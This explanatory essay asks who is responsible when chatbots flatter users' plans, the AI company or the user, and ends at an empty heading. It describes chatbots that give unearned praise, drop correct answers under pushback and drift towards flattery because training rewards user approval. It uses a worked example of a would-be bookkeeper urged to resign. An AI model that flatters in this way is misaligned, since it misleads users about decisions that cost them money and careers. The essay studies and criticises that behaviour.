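# Who is responsible when a chatbot flatters a user's plans: the AI company or the user

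## What it means for a chatbot to flatter a user's ideas

In AI research, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to say what the user wants to hear when the evidence does not support it. The term entered the field through an analogy with people. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote of people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses that line as one of its starting points. Later researchers mostly stopped implying a motive. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat sycophancy as a pattern in what a model writes, because researchers can seldom observe an intention behind it.

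Sycophancy takes two broad forms. In factual sycophancy, a chatbot agrees with a user's false claim about something anyone could check, such as a date or a sum. In sycophancy about ideas, it gives unwarranted approval to the user's own plans, decisions or work, where there is often no single correct answer. A chatbot that never gets a date wrong can still praise a bad business plan. If the user then acts on the praise and loses money, it is not obvious whether the user or the company that built the chatbot should be held responsible.

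### One question, three replies

Suppose a person asks a chatbot whether to leave a salaried job to start a bookkeeping business for local restaurants. They have $60,000 in savings, spend $4,000 a month, and have no customers yet. They say the savings should last two years and that they have wanted to do this for as long as they can remember.

At $4,000 a month, the savings will last 15 months, not two years, and less once the business has expenses. A chatbot might still reply that two years is plenty of time to find customers. This is factual sycophancy, and anyone can catch it by checking the arithmetic.

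Now suppose the chatbot correctly replies that the money will last 15 months and that restaurants need bookkeepers. But it also calls the plan brilliant and carefully thought out, tells the person that they have what it takes, and urges them to resign. This is sycophancy about ideas, because the person described only a wish and a bank balance, and nothing in their message supports the praise or the advice.

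In a measured reply, the chatbot would conclude from the same facts that resigning now is premature, because the person has no customers and enough money for 15 months. It would suggest signing up two or three restaurants in the evenings first, and deciding in advance what income would justify leaving. This reply can be as friendly as the cheering one, and it need not discourage the person from ever starting the business.

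Approval is sometimes warranted. If eight restaurants had already signed contracts worth $5,000 a month, a chatbot that called this a reasonable time to leave would be giving sound advice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits sycophancy to "inappropriate agreement", which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a similar standard in 2026 when it screened conversations in which people sought personal guidance. One of its criteria was "praise proportional to the merit of ideas".

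Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, turn the same thought into a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet before they call it sycophantic:

1. The user gives a cue, open or implied, about what they believe, prefer or think of themselves.
2. The reply moves towards that cue, for instance by agreeing, by accepting an assumption without examining it, or by offering praise without grounds.
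3. The move costs the reply some of its "epistemic integrity", meaning its grounding in evidence, its willingness to correct, or its coverage of the alternatives that matter.

The person's lifelong wish to run a business is a cue, and the cheering reply shifts to match it by offering unfounded praise. The reply meets the third condition because it leaves out the missing customers. A measured reply with a kind word about ambition would not meet that condition, since warmth alone does not withhold information from the user. A reply can flatter the user without containing a factual error.

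### Why unearned approval is harder to detect

Researchers can test for factual sycophancy because they already know the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a response that matches the user's claim when that claim is false. In the savings example, the user claims 24 months and the correct answer is 15, so a reply that repeats 24 is sycophantic. Researchers can also check whether the model gets the answer right when the user gives no opinion. In the experiments in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), all but the smallest model rejected incorrect statements close to 100% of the time under that condition. When the user endorsed the same statements, the models tended to agree with them.

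The question of whether to resign has no *y\**. The outcome would not supply one either, since a reckless plan can succeed by luck and a sensible one can fail. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the cheering reply, because the problems are the word "brilliant" and the failure to mention customers. Ye and colleagues observe that hedging, selective framing and omission leave no clear disagreement for a test to detect. The model's assessment of the plan may not have changed, a point *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) makes about excessive praise and validation in general. The model might therefore write the cheering reply and still list every risk in the plan if asked.

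Two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) put Google's Gemini at opposite ends of their sycophancy rankings. SycEval, which measures whether a model changes its answer to a factual question when the user objects, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered. ELEPHANT, which scores open-ended advice for validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, ranked it the least. Ye and colleagues compared the two rankings and concluded that the benchmarks measure different behaviours. They warn that a model trained to hold firm against factual objections may stay highly sycophantic in social matters. Most of the 70 papers they reviewed (44) covered models openly giving in on verifiable questions, while 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, reasoning or work.

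There are substitutes for an answer key, but each requires a judgement of its own. ELEPHANT compares a model's advice with people's answers to the same questions, so it depends on how candid those people were. Another method compares how far the model moves towards the user's view with how far a perfectly rational reasoner would move on the same evidence, so someone has to decide what a rational reasoner would do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead label each claim by the support it has, with labels that include "valid", "invalid", "unsupported", "contested" and "unverifiable". The belief that the bookkeeping business will pay its owner's bills would probably count as unsupported, and a labeller could decide that without knowing how the business will turn out. An AI model that graded replies under this scheme matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 275 of 299 examples,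 which suggests that whether a claim is unwarranted is more than a matter of taste. However, the labellers had helped write the study and had talked through their disagreements first, so strangers might agree less often.

Experts disagree about borderline cases. Ye and colleagues asked 106 researchers to rate behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise of the user scored 1.74, while deference conveyed only through tone or by avoiding criticism scored 0.21, close to neutral. However, the researchers rated selective presentation of information in favour of the user's opinion as sycophantic. Most of them would presumably object to the compliments in the cheering reply, but some might read its silence about customers as tact and others as slanted advice.

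### How a chatbot is made

A chatbot runs on a language model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the message about the $60,000, it might produce an answer, three more questions of the same sort, or the rest of an online discussion.

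Developers then train the model on prompts paired with good answers, a stage usually called supervised fine-tuning (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, *Don't Blame The Preferences*, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes these answers from both human writers and existing models (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). If thousands of the answers open with a compliment, the model will tend to open with one too.

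Next comes preference training, in which developers train the model to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which paid raters compare several responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use those marks to train a second model, the preference model, to predict what raters will like. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the preference model. If raters pick enthusiastic replies over measured ones more often than not across many prompts, the chatbot will drift towards enthusiasm.

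A reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to raise, and a company normally combines several. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. How the company weights these signals shapes the chatbot. Some scores come from an AI model that grades answers against a judge rubric, which is a set of written criteria. A rubric that rewards "supportiveness" may or may not allow a high score for an answer that tells someone to keep their job.

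The system prompt and personalisation also influence the model's answers after training, each time someone uses the product. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It can set a tone, and the company can change it without retraining the model. Personalisation adapts the model's answers to the user by giving it a user profile, stored memories or past conversations. The would-be bookkeeper's profile might include years of complaints about the boss.

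Before a wide release, a company may also run an A/B test, in which it gives different users different versions of the product and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a test can show that people enjoyed an answer, but it doesn't measure whether they were right to resign from their jobs a month later.

### The first studies

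Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published the first large measurement of sycophancy in language models in 2022. Each prompt began with a user's short biography and views on politics, philosophy or language research, then posed a disputed question with a choice of answers. The researchers counted how often the model sided with the user. They suspected that flaws in human preferences caused the behaviour, but their results did not settle the question. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, a writer who goes by nostalgebraist reran the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

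Sharma and colleagues went beyond opinion questions and tested five assistants in public use, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, on four tasks. In the three tasks about facts, the assistants often gave up correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", leaned towards answers the user had suggested, and repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The fourth task came closer to sycophancy about ideas. The researchers asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again with one sentence added, such as "I wrote" the poem or "I really like" the argument. The feedback grew more positive even though the text was the same. This design has the great advantage of needing no answer key, but it cannot detect a model that overpraises everyone equally, because that model's feedback would not change.

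"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons that human raters had made between pairs of responses. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which one the rater preferred, although truthfulness also raised a response's chances. In a second test, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that endorsed a user's misconception above a short correction 95% of the time. However, the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts, and the correction came without an explanation. When the truthful reply explained the error, the preference model usually favoured it, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The test used factual misconceptions, so it is only indirect evidence about praise for a business plan. Sycophancy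 was also present before reinforcement learning began, and the paper concludes that human preferences are one cause among several.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the would-be bookkeeper resigns after reading the encouraging reply, finds one customer in 15 months and spends the $60,000. Calling someone responsible for this loss can mean that they caused it. The chatbot's reply helped cause it if the person would otherwise have stayed in the job. The person's own decision also helped cause it, as did the restaurants that hired someone else, so causation alone rarely settles such disputes.

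Being responsible can also mean deserving moral blame, which depends on what each party knew or ought to have known, and on what they could reasonably have done about it. A company that released a chatbot despite good evidence that it gave unearned praise deserves more blame than one that had no warning. Users also deserve more blame if they had read that chatbots flatter and still skipped the obvious step of asking a few restaurant owners.

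Legal liability is also separate, and means that a court can order someone to pay. The law has its own rules about proof, what counts as a defective product and purely financial losses, so a party can deserve blame without being liable. It can also owe damages for harm it did not intend.

The last sense of responsibility is the duty to fix the problem so that the next person does not receive the same reply. Someone can have that duty without being to blame for what has already happened. OpenAI accepted a duty of this kind when it wrote, after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT more flattering, that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". It did not accept liability for any particular user's losses by saying so.

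Some argue that companies are responsible for the harm that unearned praise does, because they choose the training data, the reward signals and when to release the chatbot, and can change its behaviour for every user at once. Others argue that users are responsible for their decisions and the results, because they are adults who know far more about their own lives than the fallible program they consult.

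## The case that companies are responsible

The argument for holding companies responsible has five premises:

1. The company controls how its chatbot behaves.
2. It knows that the chatbot flatters people.
3. It can foresee harm, because it knows that people ask chatbots about money and careers.
4. It gains when people come back, and flattery brings them back.
5. It can prevent the harm more cheaply than millions of separate users can.

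The first four premises are empirical, and so is the fifth once someone has settled which burdens to count. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the moral principle that a party should answer for harm if it controls a risk, knows about it, profits from it and could reduce it without much burden, but does nothing. Most people would accept this about a landlord with a faulty boiler. Unlike a faulty boiler, however, praise does no damage until the user acts on it.

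The premises also support different kinds of responsibility. The company's control over the chatbot and its ability to prevent flattery easily are reasons to give it the duty to fix the chatbot, even if nobody has behaved badly. Its knowledge of the flattery, its foresight of the harm and its gain from the flattery are reasons to blame it.

### Control and knowledge

In *AI Chatbots and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) writes that nothing about generative AI makes chatbots sycophantic and that "it's a design decision by the companies". The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2026) makes a weaker claim in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. Lange's argument requires only that the developer chose, maintains and can revise every feature the user deals with.

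Companies can object that they do not write the replies and that training produces behaviour nobody picked, but a company can control a tendency it never intended, provided it can measure and change it. Schneier therefore claims more than the argument needs. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) concede that a chatbot can mislead people without anyone intending it and that attempts to correct a model sometimes fail, but add that developers can tune a model's tone, including how deferential it is. They also observe that some platforms show manipulative behaviour that others do not, which suggests that design choices matter.

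A company has less control over a model it trained but does not run. Lange assigns the duties to whoever makes the relevant decisions, but leaves open what anyone owes to people who download and modify a model.

No large developer could plausibly claim ignorance of the problem after OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025. It is harder to establish what a company knew before a particular release. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, lists questions that investigators could ask companies. All three writers held senior posts at US consumer protection agencies. Their questions include what internal tests showed before launch, and whether the company ran A/B tests to see if sycophantic or non-sycophantic behaviour kept more users or sold more subscriptions. A company that kept the flattering version because it sold better would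 be especially to blame.

If companies were responsible only for harm they knew about, they could avoid responsibility by not looking. Lange argues that a company that could detect a pattern of harm across its users has a duty to look for it. On this view, a company that doesn't look has failed its users, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. Lange acknowledges the drawback that a company can find such patterns only by observing its users more closely.

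Outsiders also have trouble finding out whose job it is to check. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026) reports that the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek named no one, from staff to board level, who was accountable for responsible AI.

### Foreseeable harm

Companies should expect people to ask for this kind of advice. Joshi and colleagues list financial advice among the sensitive uses of chatbots, and Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that people increasingly bring chatbots hard decisions and long-term goals. A company only needs to foresee that some of the many people who ask whether to resign will have no customers and will take encouragement seriously. It doesn't need to foresee the particular case of a would-be bookkeeper with $60,000.

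Even so, a company can foresee the question without foreseeing the loss. A loss follows only if the chatbot overpraises the plan and the user believes the praise and then does something they would not otherwise have done. There is experimental evidence for part of this chain. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that flattering advice changed people's judgements, although the advice concerned personal conflicts, not money or careers. The Georgetown list includes reports of financial harm, but a collection of reported cases can't show how common such harm is. The premise is secure if it means that some users will lose money, but much less secure if it means that a company could have predicted how many.

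Because a chatbot knows only what the user types, it has reason to ask about customers before it gives an opinion, and asking takes almost no effort. A company might cite the same limit in its defense, since the would-be bookkeeper could have had eight signed contracts and not mentioned them, but the chatbot could have asked.

### What companies gain

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the flattering chatbot than to the candid one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says in BusinessGhana's *How AI chatbots keep you chatting* that companies want people to use their products, so if users like sycophancy, that "indirectly gives them an incentive for it". Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem. They want accountability rules that recognise sycophancy as a distinct and so far unregulated kind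 of harm, and they suggest that regulators could require companies to audit a model's behaviour before releasing it.

Liking a warm reply is different from wanting to be misled about a business, so companies can't justify flattery just by saying that they give customers what they want. Eisikovits and Turner describe how OpenAI replaced an enthusiastically agreeable model in the summer of 2025, and so many subscribers complained that the company restored their access to the old one. Some of them plainly enjoyed the warmth, and there is nothing wrong with selling it to them. But someone who asks a chatbot whether to resign presumably wants to know the answer.

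The case against companies does not depend entirely on profit. Lange points out that preference training produces sycophancy whatever a developer's revenue model, so a free chatbot run by a charity could flatter people too. Profit matters more for the degree of blame, and Lange separates three situations:

| What the company trains the chatbot to improve | Lange's assessment |
|---|---|
| Signals that track whether users benefit | No conflict of interest |
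| Users' satisfaction | A problem of competence at first; disloyalty if the company knows the ratings mislead and leaves them uncorrected to protect engagement |
| Retention or revenue | A conflict of interest from the start |

Thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI said had contributed to the April 2025 update, belong in the middle row. By this standard, a company's blame for relying on these clicks depends largely on what it does after learning that they reward flattery.

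### The dark-pattern charge

Some critics call sycophancy a dark pattern, a term from web design for features that steer people against their own interests, such as a cookie notice that takes more effort to refuse than to accept. The blogger Sean Goedecke made this charge in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* at the time of OpenAI's flattering update. Joshi and colleagues include sycophancy among 37 dark patterns that can occur in chatbots, and describe it as a structural tendency to put agreement ahead of accuracy. Esben Kran of the research group Apart Research told VentureBeat that companies seeking profit and engagement may have reason to introduce or tolerate such behaviour.

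Accusing a company of introducing flattery is very different from accusing it of tolerating flattery. Older definitions of a dark pattern required intent, and one covers only designers who "knowingly confuse users". Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, drop that requirement because outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's behaviour was planned. Their definition covers any manipulative or deceptive strategy in conversation, "whether intentional or emergent", that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make. This makes the charge easier to prove but less damning, because a company can now use a dark pattern by accident. When Shi and colleagues showed 34 people examples of such behaviour, some held the companies responsible, others blamed the model or the users, and many thought the responsibility was shared or unclear.

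Joshi and colleagues also warn that the term's legal meaning is narrower than theirs. It refers to unfair or deceptive trade practices that lead people to hand over money, data or something else of value. The would-be bookkeeper's $60,000 goes to rent and groceries, not to the chatbot's maker, so that loss fits the legal definition poorly, though the subscription fee would fit better.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

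The fifth premise is based on an idea from the economics of law. When several parties could prevent a loss, there is a case for putting the burden on the "least-cost avoider", the one who can prevent it at the lowest cost, because this reduces the total society spends on accidents and precautions.

Some invented figures show how comparing the costs of prevention favours users. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs, and each would need two hours of phone calls to find out whether its encouragement was justified. If their time is worth $20 an hour, checking would cost them $40 million a year in total. If the company could make the chatbot candid for $10 million a year, it could prevent the problem for a quarter of that cost. The change would also reach people who would never have made the calls.

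But anyone about to resign should probably call a few restaurants first. If so, the calls are part of starting a business, not an extra cost of flattery, and most of the $40 million drops out of the total. The calls also guard against the person's own optimism, which no change to the chatbot would remove. The company's costs should include the losses from sound plans that people abandon because a more sceptical chatbot put them off. Either side's costs could be higher, depending on the size of these amounts.

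The academic literature leans towards holding developers responsible. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to identify developers, rather than the operators who deploy AI systems, as the least-cost avoiders, meaning those who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent harm as the systems become more autonomous, or as developers come to know much more about them than operators do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus, with a range of caveats, that developers are better placed to prevent harm than users or operators, but does not argue the point itself. Both works are mainly about very large losses from advanced AI, which an ordinary user could do little to stop, whereas a person deciding whether to resign can do a good deal to avoid a bad outcome.

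The point about unequal knowledge does apply to chatbots. The would-be bookkeeper sees one reply and cannot tell whether the chatbot calls every plan brilliant, but the company can find out in an afternoon by sending it a thousand plans of varying quality.

In proposals published by Georgetown Law in November 2025, Nguyen, Meyer and Levine suggested ways to prevent sycophancy. Companies would name the executives responsible for it, publish who approved each release, and stop rewarding executives for flattering designs that keep users at the expense of safety. They would also separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue. Independent auditors would examine the models, and government agencies would at least be able to review their work. Companies would notify users who had received harmful sycophantic replies, and would recall a chatbot if they could not curb the dangerous ones.

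The paper mainly concerns mental health and children, and a recall would be a drastic response to overpraised business plans. Named executives and separate revenue targets would suit either problem. The paper also concedes that companies are unlikely to adopt these measures unprompted, because they may conflict with how the companies make money. This complicates the claim that prevention is cheap, since a measure that costs society little can still cost the company a lot in lost return visits. That is a reason for outside pressure.

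### The argument from selective effort

Another argument is that by training chatbots to get facts right, companies have made the chatbots' failures of judgement more dangerous. Someone who has had a year of correct answers about tax deadlines and spreadsheet formulas has good reason to trust the next answer. If they then ask whether to resign, that trust carries over, even though the company may have taken far less care with answers of this kind.

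The argument depends on two factual claims. The first is that people who find a chatbot accurate about facts come to trust its judgement too. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, and participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "honest". We would expect this if the claim were true. However, the researchers did not vary how accurate the chatbot had been about facts, so they did not test whether accuracy produces trust in its judgement. They also found that people trusted a reply less when told that an AI had written it, yet it swayed them just as much, so trust may explain only part of flattery's influence.

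The second claim is that companies took less care over judgement. Outsiders can observe the results but not the effort, and poor results may only mean that judgement is harder to train. Anderson and colleagues give a good reason to think it is. Preference training works well when a rater can judge success at once, for example by checking whether code runs. Advice about someone's life proves good or bad much later, when it is difficult to trace the outcome to a particular reply, which machine learning researchers call a credit-assignment problem. As the delay grows, feedback becomes sparse and unreliable, and training relies on whatever signal is plentiful, usually how pleased the user is now. The would-be bookkeeper gives a thumbs-up within seconds, but the company may never hear that their bank account was empty 15 months later.

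Developers also lack a set of correct answers to personal questions, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in an earlier version of their study. These difficulties could explain much of the gap without any neglect, but they only partly excuse it. A company can train its chatbot to mention the missing customers without knowing whether the bookkeeping business will succeed. Raters could mark down praise that nothing in the user's message supports, and the labelling experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that people can largely agree on which praise is unsupported. Anderson and colleagues add that established psychological questionnaires can measure several of the delayed outcomes. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being, in which a person could ask the chatbot to act as a coach and challenge them.

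Effort on one task does not by itself create a duty on another, and a rule that penalised companies for partial success would give them a reason not to improve accuracy. If companies have a duty here, it comes from inviting users to trust a chatbot's advice as much as its factual answers. A chatbot answers tax questions and career questions in the same window and the same confident tone, with no sign that one answer is less reliable than the other. A company could meet the duty by improving the chatbot's judgement or by telling users plainly where that judgement is weak. Since a company can give a warning however hard the training proves to be, the argument supports a duty to warn more firmly than a duty to get the advice right.

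### The comparison with human advisers

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers also invite trust, and in many settings they owe fiduciary duties, which require them to put the client's interests ahead of their own. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), Jacob Erickson argues that similar duties arise when a company designs a chatbot to behave like a human adviser. The claim is a moral one, since Erickson accepts that chatbots currently have no fiduciary duty to users. Erickson answers the objection that a hammer owes nobody loyalty by saying that the duties would fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot. A chatbot, unlike a hammer, also presents itself as an adviser on every part of its user's life.

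Lange offers a more exact test of whether a company is a user's fiduciary. The company must have discretion over interests that matter greatly to the user, the user must be unable to protect those interests alone, and the user must come to rely on the company over time. These conditions are not enough, because an employer has similar discretion over its workers without being their fiduciary. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user, and Lange thinks it does this by designing a chatbot that appears attentive and concerned.

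The company would then have four duties. The duty of loyalty would bar it from letting its interest in return visits shape the advice. The duty of care would require it to look for harm that users cannot see for themselves. The duty of candour would require it to disclose important facts, presumably including a known tendency to flatter. The duty of good faith would limit its reasons for changing the chatbot later.

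The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Lange's duties apply to extended use, so they would cover someone who has confided in a chatbot for months but probably not someone who asks it a single question about resigning. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) observes that commissions and sales targets often weaken human advisers' duty to clients, and that an AI adviser need not share this self-interest. But software without interests of its own can still serve someone else's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that use a user's confidential information for marketing.

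A more fundamental difference is that a conflict of interest is harder to remove from a chatbot than from a financial adviser. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a regulator can ban the commission and leave the adviser to do the same job. When a company trains a chatbot to increase engagement, the conflict shapes the advice itself, and Lange notes that current methods cannot easily separate the two. Lange concludes that a company must stop the activity if it can neither eliminate nor neutralise such a conflict. This conclusion follows from taking the analogy seriously, though few people would apply it to an overpraised business plan.

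The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected to treating digital platforms in general as fiduciaries. According to Lange, they worry about enforcement on that scale and fear that the label could displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting fiduciary duties to extended use of AI assistants and offering them as a supplement to regulation.

A breach of loyalty also does not require a loss. A trustee who invests a client's money in a venture that the trustee personally profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. Similarly, a company that let its engagement targets shape the advice would have wronged the would-be bookkeeper even if the business had thrived. If the business failed, proving the breach would not settle how much of the $60,000 the company should answer for, because the person also decided to resign.

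## The case that users are responsible, and the case for sharing responsibility

The would-be bookkeeper could have ignored the chatbot but wrote the resignation letter, and nobody knew more about the savings, the missing customers or how much the business mattered. People who hold users responsible start from these facts. They can admit that chatbots flatter and companies could do better, and still think an adult who acts on flattery should bear the consequences.

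### The decision between the advice and the loss

FIRE, a US free-speech organisation, argues in *The case for treating adults as adults* that people decide what to ask a chatbot, which replies to keep and how to use them. It says adulthood includes "the freedom to err". The essay responds to lawsuits over adults who reported delusions and emotional trauma after long conversations with ChatGPT. Its argument fits the bookkeeping business better than it fits those cases, because someone planning a career change can usually think clearly about it.

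Users also have time to reconsider advice before acting on it. The would-be bookkeeper could have slept on the plan, shown it to a friend or called a restaurant, and any of these might have kept the praise from leading to the loss.

But a free decision doesn't always clear the person who influenced it. Someone who buys a used car after the seller lies about its mileage signs the contract freely, but the seller is still responsible for the lie. Whether a chatbot company shares responsibility depends largely on what the user knew. If the would-be bookkeeper knew that the chatbot called every plan brilliant and resigned anyway, they alone would be responsible for the loss. If they took the praise for an honest assessment, they chose freely on bad information, and the company that supplied it keeps some of the responsibility. Even then, they already knew the most important fact, that they had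 no customers.

### Warnings, one-sided stories and requests for criticism

Companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, so users can be expected to know this. But a flattering reply can be free of errors. A warning that the chatbot tends to overpraise people's plans would shift more responsibility to users. Tech Policy Press objects to disclaimers more generally and argues that a company should be liable for chatbot advice that would be malpractice from a human lawyer, doctor or therapist. That comparison is weaker for flattery about plans, because encouraging someone to start a business doesn't require a professional licence.

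Users also help to produce the flattery. The would-be bookkeeper might have failed to mention the missing customers, or argued with the measured reply until the chatbot gave way, as chatbots often do. A person who argues a chatbot into agreement can hardly complain that it misled them. Most one-sided accounts are more innocent, since people describe their plans as they see them and may not notice what they have omitted.

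OpenAI made a version of the steering argument after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over their son's suicide. Its court filing, quoted by PC Gamer, attributed the harm at least partly to the boy's "misuse" of ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Carrier Management (2025) that Raine had engaged with the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". That case is much graver than one about a flattered business plan, but Edelson's reply applies to both. Telling one's own side and objecting to unwelcome answers are normal ways to use a chatbot, and a company should design for them.

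The user can also ask for criticism. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users wrote instructions or invented personas to get franker answers, and others put the same question to several chatbots. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all.

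Such instructions can work well. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, told one version of an OpenAI model to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. Under repeated challenges on factual questions, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time with this instruction and 59.6% without it. The Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), reports a simulation at Georgia Tech in which an instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that endorsed delusions.

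If one sentence can reduce flattery this much, a user who risks $60,000 without typing it has been careless. However, the company could write the same sentence once for everybody, and users won't think to forbid flattery unless they already suspect it. Naveed and Fain also put their instruction in the system prompt, so a request typed mid-conversation might have less effect.

### The charge of paternalism

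Starting a business without customers is lawful, and some people who do it succeed. A chatbot that refused to help anyone resign until they had signed contracts with customers would stop good gambles as well as bad ones. It would also impose its maker's attitude to risk on people who might reasonably prefer to spend 15 months trying than to keep wondering whether the business would have worked.

In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), describes the company's principle as "Treat our adult users like adults", which means giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom. A month later, according to Fortune (2025), he said OpenAI would let users pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". He was discussing matters such as flirtation and erotica, but the principle applies at least as well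 to careers.

Liability might make companies more controlling. Techdirt (2025) argues that legal responsibility for suicides creates perverse incentives and encourages companies to monitor private conversations. By the same reasoning, a company liable for failed businesses might train its chatbot to discourage all business plans, because users are unlikely to sue over a business they never started.

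This is a good argument against letting a chatbot veto plans, but it gives little reason for the chatbot to be less candid. The measured reply leaves the decision with the user and gives them more to base it on, whereas unearned praise makes an informed choice harder. Altman seems to accept something like this, writing in an August 2025 post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread* that treating adults like adults will sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". That goes further than candour requires, because someone at the company must then decide what users really want. A company can avoid this by having the chatbot state a plan's main weaknesses and then help with whatever the user chooses.

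### What users asked for when GPT-4o disappeared

In August 2025, some users objected strongly when OpenAI changed ChatGPT for their own good. On 7 August, the company made GPT-5 the default model and removed most users' access to GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, report that OpenAI designed some of GPT-5's changes to minimise sycophancy. Some users complained that the company had removed the chatbot's personality. Subscribers organised under the hashtag #Keep4o, and their complaints won the old model back within days. Altman later promised to restore some of the personality too.

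OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, six months after bringing it back. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its "conversational style and warmth". The company said that newer models now had friendlier styles and controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand if it includes people on free accounts, who could not choose the model.

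The protests peaked around the retirement and have not entirely stopped. An October 2026 article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, described supporters asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 #Keep4o posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Others objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. One user wrote, "Taking away user choice is like a tyrant parent yanking the plate away." Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as the rest to use the language of rights.

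Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, these shares gave each reason, and a post could count towards two:

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% |
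| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personal support with work, study, decisions and the like, or a shared history | 11% |

None of these reasons is a request for bad advice. But this is weak evidence that nobody wanted flattery, because Wu had no category for it and people rarely describe praise they enjoy as undeserved. The posts also came from only 6,270 accounts, a tiny and unusually committed fraction of ChatGPT's users. Some of the anger may have been about losing a familiar product. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users again complained that the replacement was worse, as Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

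### Whether wanting warmth means accepting bad advice

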